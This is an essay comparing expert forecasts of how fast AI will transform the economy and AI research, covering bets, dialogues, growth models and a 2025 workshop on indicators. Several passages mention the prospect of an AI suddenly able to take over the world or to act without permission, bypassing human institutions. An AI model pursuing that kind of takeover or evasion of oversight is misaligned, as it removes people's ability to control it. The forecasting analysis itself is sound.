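Many of the disagreements between Kokotajlo and Narayanan would probably be smaller if they agreed on when AI could do difficult work reliably without much real-world practice. Most of the observations that would shift Narayanan's view involve AI doing such work. Kokotajlo said that if AI never came to automate AI research, he would perhaps agree with Narayanan about the world in 2030. He also defines superintelligence partly by its ability to pursue goals independently in the world.

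Cotra described a future in which chief executives are in charge only on paper, because firms must let AI make their decisions in order to compete. Narayanan said that we are definitely headed for that world, but he expected it to take decades. He compared this reliance on AI to the way companies now depend on the internet.

Those decades have at least two possible explanations. AI might take that long to become good enough at running a company, which would be an autonomy crux. Or it might be good enough much sooner, but firms might take decades to trust it and reorganise around it, which would be an institution crux. Narayanan seems to believe both. He expects each advance to automate some tasks, and people's jobs to then shift towards whatever AI still can't do. He also doubts that "running a successful company" is a fixed ability, since success means having an advantage over competitors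 who can use the same AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor kept their view despite later evidence about autonomy. In May 2026, they and three colleagues examined Google's report that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticised Google for describing instructions thousands of lines long as a single prompt, and for not releasing the code. Still, they wrote that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help. In the same week, Kapoor and Narayanan continued to defend their forecast of slow effects on jobs.

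Narayanan's doubts about autonomy and his doubts about institutions are each enough to support a slow forecast. If he gives AGI at most a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, he can't give more than a 1% chance to AGI transforming the economy by then, even if he thinks institutions would adopt it immediately. If he came to think AGI was 50% likely by 2030, he could still expect little economic change by then because adoption would be slow. He would have to give up both doubts to share Kokotajlo's forecast. Kokotajlo's forecast is easier to overturn because it depends heavily on AI automating its own research.

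### Comparing whole worldviews

Narayanan thinks forecasters pay too much attention to narrow yes-or-no questions. The claim that the outside world limits AI's progress is too broad for Metaculus, a forecasting website, but he thinks it can still be tested. In his conversation with Cotra, he proposed that people set out what each worldview predicts across many indicators, collect data and judge which worldview fits the data better.

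Cotra gave an example of how a narrow measure can mislead. The writer Steve Newman had suggested tracking the share of real problems solved by AI rather than people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But as AI improves, people will use it for every kind of problem it can handle, leaving only the problems it can't. The measure might then show little progress even if AI had transformed programming. A forecaster who looked at several indicators, including how much software people produced and how programmers spent their time, would be less likely to be misled.

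Many weak indicators can also add up to strong evidence. Suppose two worldviews start out equally likely, and each of eight results is twice as likely under the first as under the second. If the results are independent, they shift the odds to 256 to 1 in favor of the first. But if all eight have the same cause, such as a single improvement in coding, they may shift the odds only to 2 to 1. The two camps may also disagree about how independent the results are.

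The main objection is that this method leaves too much to judgement. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a detailed forecast, *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor think its predictions about technology were remarkably accurate but those about social effects were mostly wrong, and they say that he has accepted the second point. A judge would therefore favour Kokotajlo's worldview or theirs depending on whether technology or social effects got more weight. They have also noticed that each camp becomes more certain of its own interpretation as more data about AI adoption appears.

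The AI Futures Project makes a related complaint that it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to say when they expected transformative AI. It guessed from their comparison with the Industrial Revolution that they might mean 50 to 100 years, but they have never given such a figure. Without a date, even several years of rapid change might not clearly contradict them.

Both camps could reduce the problem by choosing the indicators, their weights and the judges before the results come in. Narayanan and Kapoor have taken part in efforts to agree on indicators. They also plan to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for testing AI agents, into a warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They regard such capabilities as necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, so the system would also need to measure how organisations use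 the agents.

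## Debates over whether agency, experiments or computing power set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economy to absorb AI gradually. The participants in four other exchanges all took a much more sudden transformation seriously. Even so, in one exchange, one participant thought AI might be able to do nearly all remote work within four years, while another thought it would take forty. Because the participants shared many assumptions, it is easier to trace their disagreements to particular beliefs.

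### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The two then argued about it in an online chat.

Christiano had predicted a "slow takeoff", in which world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even that requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. He expected AI to become steadily more useful in every field, including AI research, and at some point to double the speed of AI research as a whole. It might double the speed again six months later, then again after three months, and so on. If the interval halves each time, all the later doublings fit into one year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … =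 12 months).

Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth, of perhaps 5% a year, until an AI suddenly became able to take over the world. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which the chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 more on average, but keeps growing if each produces 1.001. He also noted that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. Christiano's essay had already answered this point by arguing that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so usefulness should grow more smoothly.

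Although Yudkowsky expects a sudden transformation, he made the same kind of argument about institutions that slow forecasters make. He wrote that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, and that a flawless AI translator would not remove legal barriers to trade and migration. So he expected weaker AI to add little to growth, and thought the first AI with an enormous effect would be one that could bypass the bureaucracy. Narayanan expects slow institutions to make the transformation gradual. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is less about institutions than about autonomy, because they differ on whether an AI could ever act without permission.

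Christiano accepted part of this argument. He said he would be wrong if human gatekeepers, such as journal editors, kept AI research as a whole from ever doubling its speed. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and then one day changed their minds.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to turn their disagreement into a bet. Yudkowsky listed events he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own, including a company spending $10 trillion to train one model and fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano did not expect many such programmers, and thought no one would spend $10 trillion on a model until people had faced the main danger from AI. He was willing to bet on a four-year doubling of the economy, but Yudkowsky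 could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, so it would pay out too late to be satisfying.

In a later conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that a system called EfficientZero might flatly contradict Christiano's view, because it had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames. But he had trouble finding out how many frames its predecessor would have needed, and without that number he could not say how sudden the improvement was.

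Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the question of whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) set out in advance how he would interpret the result.

A gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 (16% against 8%), which is one bit of evidence. No gold would favour Christiano by about 1.1 to 1 (92% against 84%), which is roughly an eighth of a bit. Christiano also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

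But he thought they would learn little from the result about their deeper disagreement. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a surprise there would not show that progress comes in jumps in fields where companies already spend heavily. There was also almost no trend to extrapolate, and both men were optimistic about similar methods. He described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The question does not fit any of the three kinds of crux about speed, because Olympiad problems take hours, require no laboratory and need no one's approval.

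Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes formal proofs, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025). In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano confirmed that the question of whether AI would win gold had resolved to yes. He had said he would update somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years without being able to solve the hardest problems. It won gold only in the last of the four years. One reader commented that by then they had lost track of which theories had produced the disagreement.

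### More researchers, more ideas, more output

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mainly about what would happen before AI became extremely powerful. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu started from AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do, and asked what would happen to the economy. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, was working at Open Philanthropy at the time. Besiroglu was a researcher at MIT and at Epoch, which studies trends in AI.

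Besiroglu and Clancy defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. Income per person grew by about 2% a year in the twentieth century, so ten years of 20% growth would equal about 90 years at the old rate. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth, given such AI, at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

Besiroglu's argument starts from the economist Paul Romer's observation that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it can build a copy of every existing farm and factory, which doubles output. But the extra workers also include researchers, and everyone can use what they discover. If their ideas make the whole economy 10% more productive, output rises by a factor of 2.2. The country can then afford more workers and machines, and the next round of growth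 is larger.

In the past, a richer economy could support more people, but human populations can't grow by more than a few per cent a year. AI workers run on chips, so an investor can create more by buying chips. Besiroglu thought electricity and computers never caused explosive growth because neither could fully replace human labour.

Clancy agreed that the theory implied this, and described another model, by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, that shows how much automation it would take. In this model, innovation requires a huge number of different tasks, all of them essential. If machines do half of the tasks instantly, and the people who used to do them retrain for the rest, each remaining task has twice as many workers, so innovation goes only twice as fast.

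If discoveries also get harder, so that each task needs 1% more hours every year, automating 1% of tasks a year frees just enough workers to compensate. The economy then keeps growing at a steady 2%. That resembles the twentieth century, when machines took over a lot of work without any lasting rise in growth. In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

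Besiroglu agreed, and expected both. He thought developers would have enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks no more than a few decades after they had enough to automate the first 20%. He also thought output might still rise tenfold or a hundredfold even if AI could only ever do three quarters of all tasks. Earlier machines had each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes to everything around them, but one AI system might take over many tasks at once.

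### A billion little bottlenecks

Clancy doubted that automation would go so smoothly, and expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow it down. Some experiments take time because diseases have to progress, crops have to grow, or engineers have to build rockets before testing them. Many tasks are also hard to automate. Much work is physical, and people have never written down much of what they know about their jobs, so a robot might have to learn a trade at the speed of a human apprentice. Narayanan made a similar argument in his later conversation with Cotra, that AI must learn from real work. Other bottlenecks are institutional, such as drug approvals, planning permission and professional licences.

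He did not think any one of these would prevent explosive growth alone, but he expected their effects to add up. Industries without bottlenecks might progress explosively, but their products would become so cheap that they would make up little of GDP, and the slower industries would determine most of its growth.

Besiroglu gave the most detailed answer to the point about experiments. He argued that a company could launch a hundred different rockets at once instead of one a year, and that AI could design more informative experiments and replace some of them with simulations. He acknowledged that researchers who run all their tests at once can't use the results of one to improve the next. His answer is therefore strongest where researchers can list the promising designs in advance, and weaker where a single test, such as a drug trial, takes years.

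On regulation, he noted that the cost of training a given model was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 after ten years, and a government trying to restrict AI would have to monitor a very large number of people. He also thought the potential profits would give people strong reasons to remove or evade the rules, but accepted that nobody could be confident about this. Clancy found many of these replies speculative.

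Clancy and Besiroglu had tried to set the autonomy crux aside by assuming very capable AI, but it came back because Clancy's model gives very different results for "most tasks" and "all tasks". The rest of their disagreement was about experiments and institutions. Clancy kept his estimate of 10–20%. Besiroglu, who had started at 65%, ended by saying that anything from 25% to 75% would be a reasonable reading of the evidence, which still excludes Clancy's estimate.

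In 2025, Besiroglu appeared with Ege Erdil, a former colleague at Epoch, on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*. The two had founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu still expected explosive growth, but both expected AGI in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion implausible. Besiroglu had already expected automation around mid-century when he debated Clancy, so the late date does not mean he had become more sceptical.

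### Four, thirteen and forty years

*AI Timelines* (2023) is a written dialogue between three forecasters, held on the forum LessWrong that November. Its moderator, Habryka, asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. The median answers were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. The question left out most of the disagreements about institutions because it covered only what AI could do, and employers might wait years to use it.

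Kokotajlo and Cotra both expected companies to automate AI research with agents built from language models. They expected these agents to be excellent engineers but much worse than people at learning something completely new. Cotra thought this weakness, along with erratic behaviour in unusual situations, meant developers would need larger models and more tinkering. She had also noticed that the products she imagined for 2021 had only appeared in 2023. Kokotajlo had been surprised by the delay too, but he expected AI companies to use their own tools long before the rest of the economy did, and he expected those tools to do much of the tinkering.

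They also disagreed about computing power. In 2023 a company could still train a much larger model by spending more on chips. Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, she expected growth to slow because it would depend on new data centres and chip factories, which take longer to build. She gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace remote workers before this slowdown, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

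Habryka asked how automated engineers would help if most progress came from computing power. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, thought that about half came from better algorithms, and that AI engineers could speed up this half tenfold. If the other half continued at its old pace, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). Cotra thought a tenfold speed-up would come only after companies had reorganised their work around the first AI engineers and those engineers had improved themselves.

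### Waiting for chips and waiting for patients

Habryka and Clancy both raised cruxes about experiments, but Habryka asked whether AI researchers have to wait for computing power, while Clancy argued that scientists have to wait for patients, crops and rockets. A forecaster can accept one of these limits and reject the other. Better algorithms might let companies improve AI rapidly on the chips they already own, while a drug trial still takes five years. Or a shortage of chips might hold up AI research while existing models help laboratories run many more trials at once.

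Narayanan was close to the first position in 2024, because he thought AI research would be far easier to automate than medicine. Erdil and Besiroglu's later view is closer to the second, because they expect explosive growth without an intelligence explosion.

Habryka also asked when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023, about ten doublings. In the comments on *AI Timelines*, one reader objected that the fastest doubling so far had taken nearly 20 years, and that a power plant takes five to ten years to build. Another replied that a million superintelligences with the cooperation of a whole country might design a much faster-growing economy. This disagreement is about how quickly anyone could build the plants, so more computing power for AI research would not settle it. Erdil was wary of any argument with such a wild conclusion, since he could imagine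 a compelling story for either side.

### A scenario that would drive them further apart

Towards the end of the dialogue, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario that led to superintelligence in late 2026. Each participant then gave the probability they would assign to AGI by 2027 if events reached each stage of the scenario.

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (November 2023) | 50% | 20% | 6% |
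| 1. Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Late 2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model that plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Late 2025: an agent that keeps learning new skills and that millions treat as a coworker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does basically all of its developer's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

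The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts starts at 44 percentage points and grows to 60 by the fourth stage. So if events matched Kokotajlo's story almost exactly for about two years, both would raise their forecasts, but the gap would widen. It disappears only when AI takes over the research.

Even that agreement depends on what the fifth stage means. Erdil had assumed the AI was running the whole laboratory. When Cotra asked about an AI that could do the research but not the other work, he said he might raise his forecast only slightly, or not at all. The crux here is autonomy, since Erdil wants to see AI handle varied and unfamiliar work before he concludes that AGI is close.

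Earlier in the dialogue, the three had discussed a test of this ability. Developers would train an AI on several types of video game and then give it a type it had never seen, such as a first-person shooter. If it became decent after about an hour of play, Erdil would move substantially towards Cotra's timelines, and Cotra would move towards Kokotajlo's. But perhaps only Erdil thought that AI needed to learn this flexibly before it could transform research, and neither he nor Cotra expected to see it within a few years. They therefore had little reason to expect the test to bring their timelines closer together.

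Over dinner, Kokotajlo and Erdil found a better question, which was when AI could run Kokotajlo's machine learning experiments for him. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, had many ideas for experiments. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to build and run most of them within four years, and reported that Erdil thought this would probably not happen within 15. Each agreed to move towards the other's view if events in the first four years went against him. Kokotajlo would still design the experiments and interpret the results, so the question tests whether AI can replace engineers more than whether it can direct research.

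In early 2025 all three described how their views had changed. Cotra's timelines had shortened the most, because AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on programming tasks that take people a few hours. Her view was now similar to that of another commenter, who expected AI that could do remote work in roughly seven years, about halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's on a logarithmic scale. She had also expected AI to become a useful personal assistant, and would have adopted Kokotajlo's view if it had. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027, though he later moved it to 2029 for a time. Erdil shortened his timeline from 40 years to 30.

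A few years after the dialogue, Kokotajlo wrote that events had reached roughly the fourth stage, a few months late. Based on their 2023 answers, he and Erdil should then have been 60 points apart. But the participants had warned at the time that the stages were vague and hard to judge, and even a few months' delay matters when the question has a deadline.

### Is common sense harder than mathematics?

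In March 2025, Erdil explained on Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* why he had not moved further. He had some of the longest timelines at Epoch and expected to wait about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row. Matthew Barnett, who had some of the shortest, expected to wait 10 to 15 years. They agreed that AI would affect the economy mainly by doing ordinary work. On this view, brilliant AI scientists matter less than agency, the ability to pursue a long task with common sense and change plans when something goes wrong.

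Erdil thought agency would be unusually hard to build, for a reason related to Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines. Developers needed about 100,000 times more computing power, counting gains from better software, to improve chess programs from medium club player to world champion level. Human brains differ far less than that, so the wide range of human chess ability suggests that evolution never optimised people for chess. People differ much less in how well they handle objects or get through ordinary tasks, which suggests that evolution has already optimised those abilities. That would make them harder for AI to match, though Erdil called this a tendency with exceptions.

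Recent progress seemed to support him. In five years, AI had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in programming competitions, but he saw no comparable trend in agency. Anthropic's Claude had been trained on countless guides to the video game *Pokémon Red*, yet it needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave. Barnett had seen OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, get stuck in a loop because it couldn't find the next-page button, although he thought a language model could have identified where to click.

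Barnett thought developers might fix such failures within years by training AI on a very large number of practical tasks. Agents have since improved a great deal, as even Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in May 2026. This improvement is good evidence for Barnett's view as applied to software, but weaker evidence about the ordinary work Erdil had in mind, much of which is physical or hard to check automatically.

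Barnett also separated the arrival of capable AI from its effect on growth. He was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would produce growth above 30% a year, so his median estimate for when such growth would begin was 20 years away or slightly more. This puts him much closer to Besiroglu than to Clancy, although Clancy considered a lower growth rate.

### How many obstacles are left?

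The two also disagreed about how many obstacles remained after agency. Barnett argued that AI had mastered games, then language, then much of mathematics in about a decade, so perhaps only one or two major abilities were missing. Erdil replied that the computing power used for training had grown about a billionfold in that time and might grow only another thousandfold by 2030. He reasoned that if a billionfold increase brought three major abilities, a thousandfold increase might bring one more, which might not be agency. He added that solving one problem had tended to reveal other, unexpected ones.

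He had made a similar argument in 2023. He gave a 50% chance that models based on computing power captured most of what mattered, and said he would more or less agree with Cotra if he fully accepted them. If they were wrong, he saw no clear route to AGI and assumed much longer timescales, so he gave a one-in-three chance that automating remote work would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

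Kokotajlo thought three extra years were enough to allow for unexpected problems, while Erdil and Cotra thought forecasters should multiply the whole forecast to allow for delays. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that nobody halves the slope of a long-running trend to allow for bad luck. He had applied the multiplier only to his fastest scenario, doubling the time to AGI from two years to four, which moved the date from 2025 to 2027.

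A belief in unknown obstacles does not fit any of the three kinds of crux, because nobody can say in advance whether the next obstacle will involve agency, experiments or institutions. It is also hard to test, except by watching whether progress keeps exceeding expectations. In 2023, Erdil thought an AI company might take ten years to reach about $30 billion in annual revenue, and that AI might take five years to win Olympiad gold. By 2025 he found it plausible that OpenAI would earn $100 billion in 2029, and AI won the gold medal that summer. He cared much more about the revenue, because mathematicians do only a tiny share of the economy's work.

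Barnett asked Erdil why he did not shorten his timelines all the way now, if every surprise had shortened them. Erdil answered that he had not revised them often enough to suspect a bias. Before he studied AI, he might have guessed that growth of 30% a year was 200 years away, while Barnett would have guessed the late twenty-first century. Barnett suggested that they might have learned much the same things from the evidence but started from different places, and Erdil thought that might be right.

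## The 2025 workshop and the joint essay

Erdil and Barnett had seen much the same evidence and still disagreed by about twenty years. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on AI R&D automation to find out why experts disagree so much about it and what evidence might show who is right.

The workshop lasted a day and a half. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They discussed how AI already contributes to AI research, what would follow if it contributed much more, which indicators would distinguish the possible paths, and what governments might do. Participants could share what they heard, but not who said it.

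Both camps took part. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped write the report. Sayash Kapoor and the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini joined the discussions but not the writing. Helen Toner, who runs CSET, recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?* (2026) that these three and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued so fiercely in the first session that they carried on through the coffee break.

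That session was about the present, so there was less to dispute. One machine learning researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Most participants expected companies to use AI increasingly in research, but they disagreed about how far this could go.

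### Four models of automation

Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind. The report describes four.

In the explosive model, AI takes over a growing share of the research, and each improvement helps to produce the next. AI might raise productivity by 20% at first, then tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold. Some tasks are hard to automate initially, but faster progress soon makes it possible to automate them too.

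In the "fizzle" model, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but the improvements are too small to keep the process going. Suppose the first improvement makes AI 20% better at research, and each later one raises its ability by half the percentage of the one before (10%, then 5%, and so on). However many improvements follow, AI never becomes more than about 46% better than it was at the start. A company could automate nearly all of its research and still see progress level off.

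Another model uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a process. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 90% of the work on a 100-day project ten times faster. That part now takes 9 days instead of 90, while the rest still takes 10. The whole project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up can never exceed tenfold.

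Both camps reason this way. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding 100 times faster, but algorithmic progress only five times faster, is what the formula gives if coding is about 81% of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan use the law in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a post in their newsletter. They argue that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts that suit AI would make overall progress only a little faster. How little depends on p:

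| Speed-up of AI's share of the work | If AI's share is 50% | If it is 90% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |

If AI doubles the speed of 90% of research work, research as a whole goes 1.8 times faster. If it doubles the speed of 99%, research goes 2.0 times faster, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. When AI makes its share of the work 100 times faster, research goes about 9 times faster in the first case and 50 times faster in the second. Early measurements of how much AI speeds up research are therefore a poor guide to the limit on that speedup.

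In the "expanding pie" model, as AI takes over some tasks, researchers discover that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Toner compared this to programming, where people gave up punched cards and then low-level code, and moved on to other work. Progress could be very rapid in this model, but people would remain central to it.

Toner came away thinking there were two main cruxes. The first, an autonomy crux, is whether AI will replace everything that human researchers do. It separates the explosive model from Amdahl's law and the expanding pie. The second is how soon further bottlenecks would appear if it did. This would be an experiment crux if the bottlenecks were shortages of computing power or real-world data, but a fizzle could also happen simply because good ideas become harder to find.

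### Evidence that fits both views

Toner and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to use evidence to decide between the fast and slow views in advance, because each side can explain contrary evidence as temporary. They gave an example for each side.

In 2025 the best models still struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. A slow forecaster could take this as a sign that their general intelligence was limited. A fast forecaster could reply that the models just needed better software tools, and that their performance would catch up as soon as someone built them.

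The other example is the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. A fast forecaster expects automating these tasks to speed up the automation of the rest. But a slow forecaster may think AI has started with tasks unusually easy to describe and check. In that case, rapid progress on them only brings researchers to the next obstacle sooner.

Neither reply is unreasonable, and each implies a prediction. The fast forecaster's explanation is wrong if models still can't use a computer after developers build much better tools, and the slow forecaster's is wrong if AI masters tasks that are hard to describe and check. But either forecaster can then point to a different bottleneck, or to a different reason to expect it to disappear. If nobody has run into a bottleneck yet, it may not exist, or it may not have started to matter.

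Kapoor and Narayanan allow for bottlenecks that nobody has recognised. They point out that few people realised how important power supplies for data centres would be until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. This is a fair point about the past, but no result from an AI laboratory could rule out an obstacle that nobody has thought of. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they also wrote that readers should not become more sympathetic to their view because of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5, or more sceptical of it if a breakthrough came the next day. That is consistent, because their forecast is mainly about how slowly AI's effects will spread. It also means that Kapoor and Narayanan learn little from much of the news that excites fast forecasters.

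Toner suggested treating the dispute as three questions about an S-shaped curve: how long progress takes to accelerate, how steep it then becomes, and how high it goes before levelling off. People usually expect either a short wait, a steep climb and a high ceiling, or a long wait, a gradual climb and a low ceiling. Separating the questions lets someone change their mind about the wait but not the ceiling. By February 2026, Toner thought the wait looked short, but she was close to expecting a plateau somewhat above human level.

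### From AI research to other sciences

The participants disagreed about what else an AI could do if it could do all AI research by itself. Some found it self-evident that such an AI would be good at most other things. As Toner described this view, it might spend a week gathering data on a new task and then train a model to do it. Others thought it would still struggle to design new biological molecules or advise on foreign policy, because it would first have to find out how cells or governments react.

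Toner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to sample efficiency and serial experimentation. Sample efficiency is how well an AI can learn a new task from limited data. Suppose a company handles 20 unusual insurance claims a month. An AI that needs 10,000 examples to learn the task would wait more than 40 years for them, but one that needs 100 could learn it in five months.

Serial experimentation means using the result of one experiment to design the next. If a problem takes ten experiments in a row, each lasting six months, solving it takes five years even for an AI that analyses every result instantly. A more sample-efficient AI might need only four experiments, but each would still last six months.

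This could matter in biology, for example. In the same podcast, Abhi Mahajan, who builds AI models of cancer, pointed out that a drug can be toxic within seconds, like snake venom, or only after years. Researchers can often find this out only by observing a living body. Mahajan added that tens of thousands of doctoral students already produce very good ideas, but most of these ideas are too expensive to test. An AI that produced more ideas of the same quality would not remove this limit, though one that chose better among them might help.

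There are ways around both problems. Robots already learn many tasks in simulation, and some materials laboratories have begun to automate their experiments. If these methods work widely, or if AI learns from very little data, automated AI research could quickly have large effects elsewhere. Otherwise, any large effect on the rest of the world would come some time after AI companies are automated, which would give governments some time to respond.

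This dispute may be easier to resolve in part than the one about an explosion, because researchers can already measure some of the relevant abilities. Toner and colleagues suggest checking whether sample efficiency improves as companies automate more of their research, and how well skills learned in simulations work in the real world. Both results could show whether AI needs as much practice as Narayanan expects, though neither would show how long a drug trial must last.

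### What the participants agreed to watch

Despite these problems, the participants agreed that better evidence would be very valuable. They generated and ranked a long list of indicators, and the report includes a selection of them.

| Kind of indicator | What to watch | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Whether AI can complete long tasks, handle "messy" ones with vague goals, and learn new facts and skills as it works | Hard to measure, and only indirectly about AI research |
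| Benchmarks for AI research | Engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting a research strategy | Unlike real work, and hard to design for ideas and strategy |
| Signs inside AI companies | R&D spending, hiring, the size of tasks given to AI, the kinds of work left for people, the gap between internal and public models, the pace of algorithmic progress, and researchers' impressions | Often secret, and may change only after automation has happened |

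Toner and colleagues marked three indicators as both especially valuable and relatively easy to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of AI research, and researchers' impressions. They gave neither mark to the kinds of work left for people, although this indicator seems the best way to distinguish the expanding pie from Amdahl's law. If researchers kept finding new work that AI couldn't do, the pie would be expanding.

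The benchmarks are arranged in levels, from engineering at the bottom to research strategy at the top. AI can't automate all of AI research until it can do the work at the top level, so the most important evidence may come only shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from each level to the next.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 metrics along similar lines, including how researchers spend their time and how companies divide spending between people and computing. They found little data on the consequences of automation, such as how often human reviewers miss AI errors.

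In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tried another way to measure these abilities. Toner and Steve Newman, who had helped organise the workshop, were co-authors. The team gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded what the agents wrote.

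The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Both agents began with ideas that the graders found reasonable, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One tried and dropped six approaches in its first 14 hours, then did not change direction again in the remaining 110. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. By contrast, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that an agent in the team's previous experiment built and published an iPhone app with just two errors.

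These results fit the slow view that AI is automating the easily checked tasks first. But two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew that AI had written them, and the main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8. The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures, although that agent found better data and spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days.

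A fast forecaster could accept all of this and blame the software that ran the agents. Two-thirds of the people the team surveyed before the experiment had said this software might explain a failure. Kirgis and colleagues also accept that AI may not need these open-ended skills to speed up AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that even if AI acquires these skills, other bottlenecks may slow progress. The experiment is useful evidence about what AI agents could do in mid-2026, but neither camp had agreed in advance to change its forecast based on the results. No member of the *AI 2027* team was a co-author, though Kapoor and Narayanan have said they want critics of their view on the core team in future.

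### The search for a disagreement

At the workshop, Carlini kept asking the others where their expectations would first differ. In a note to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the participants recall looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and being surprised to find none. Toner called this "kind of a bummer", because it would be hard to tell whether AI was about to start improving itself rapidly.

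Carlini then wrote a first draft of the essay, and Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The essay came out in November 2025 and contains eleven shared claims. The first five are about the future of AI and the other six are about policy.

### What the definition of strong AGI settles

The first two claims depend on the term "strong AGI", which the six writers use for AI that learns, adapts, works autonomously and coordinates at least as well as top humans. Such AI can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

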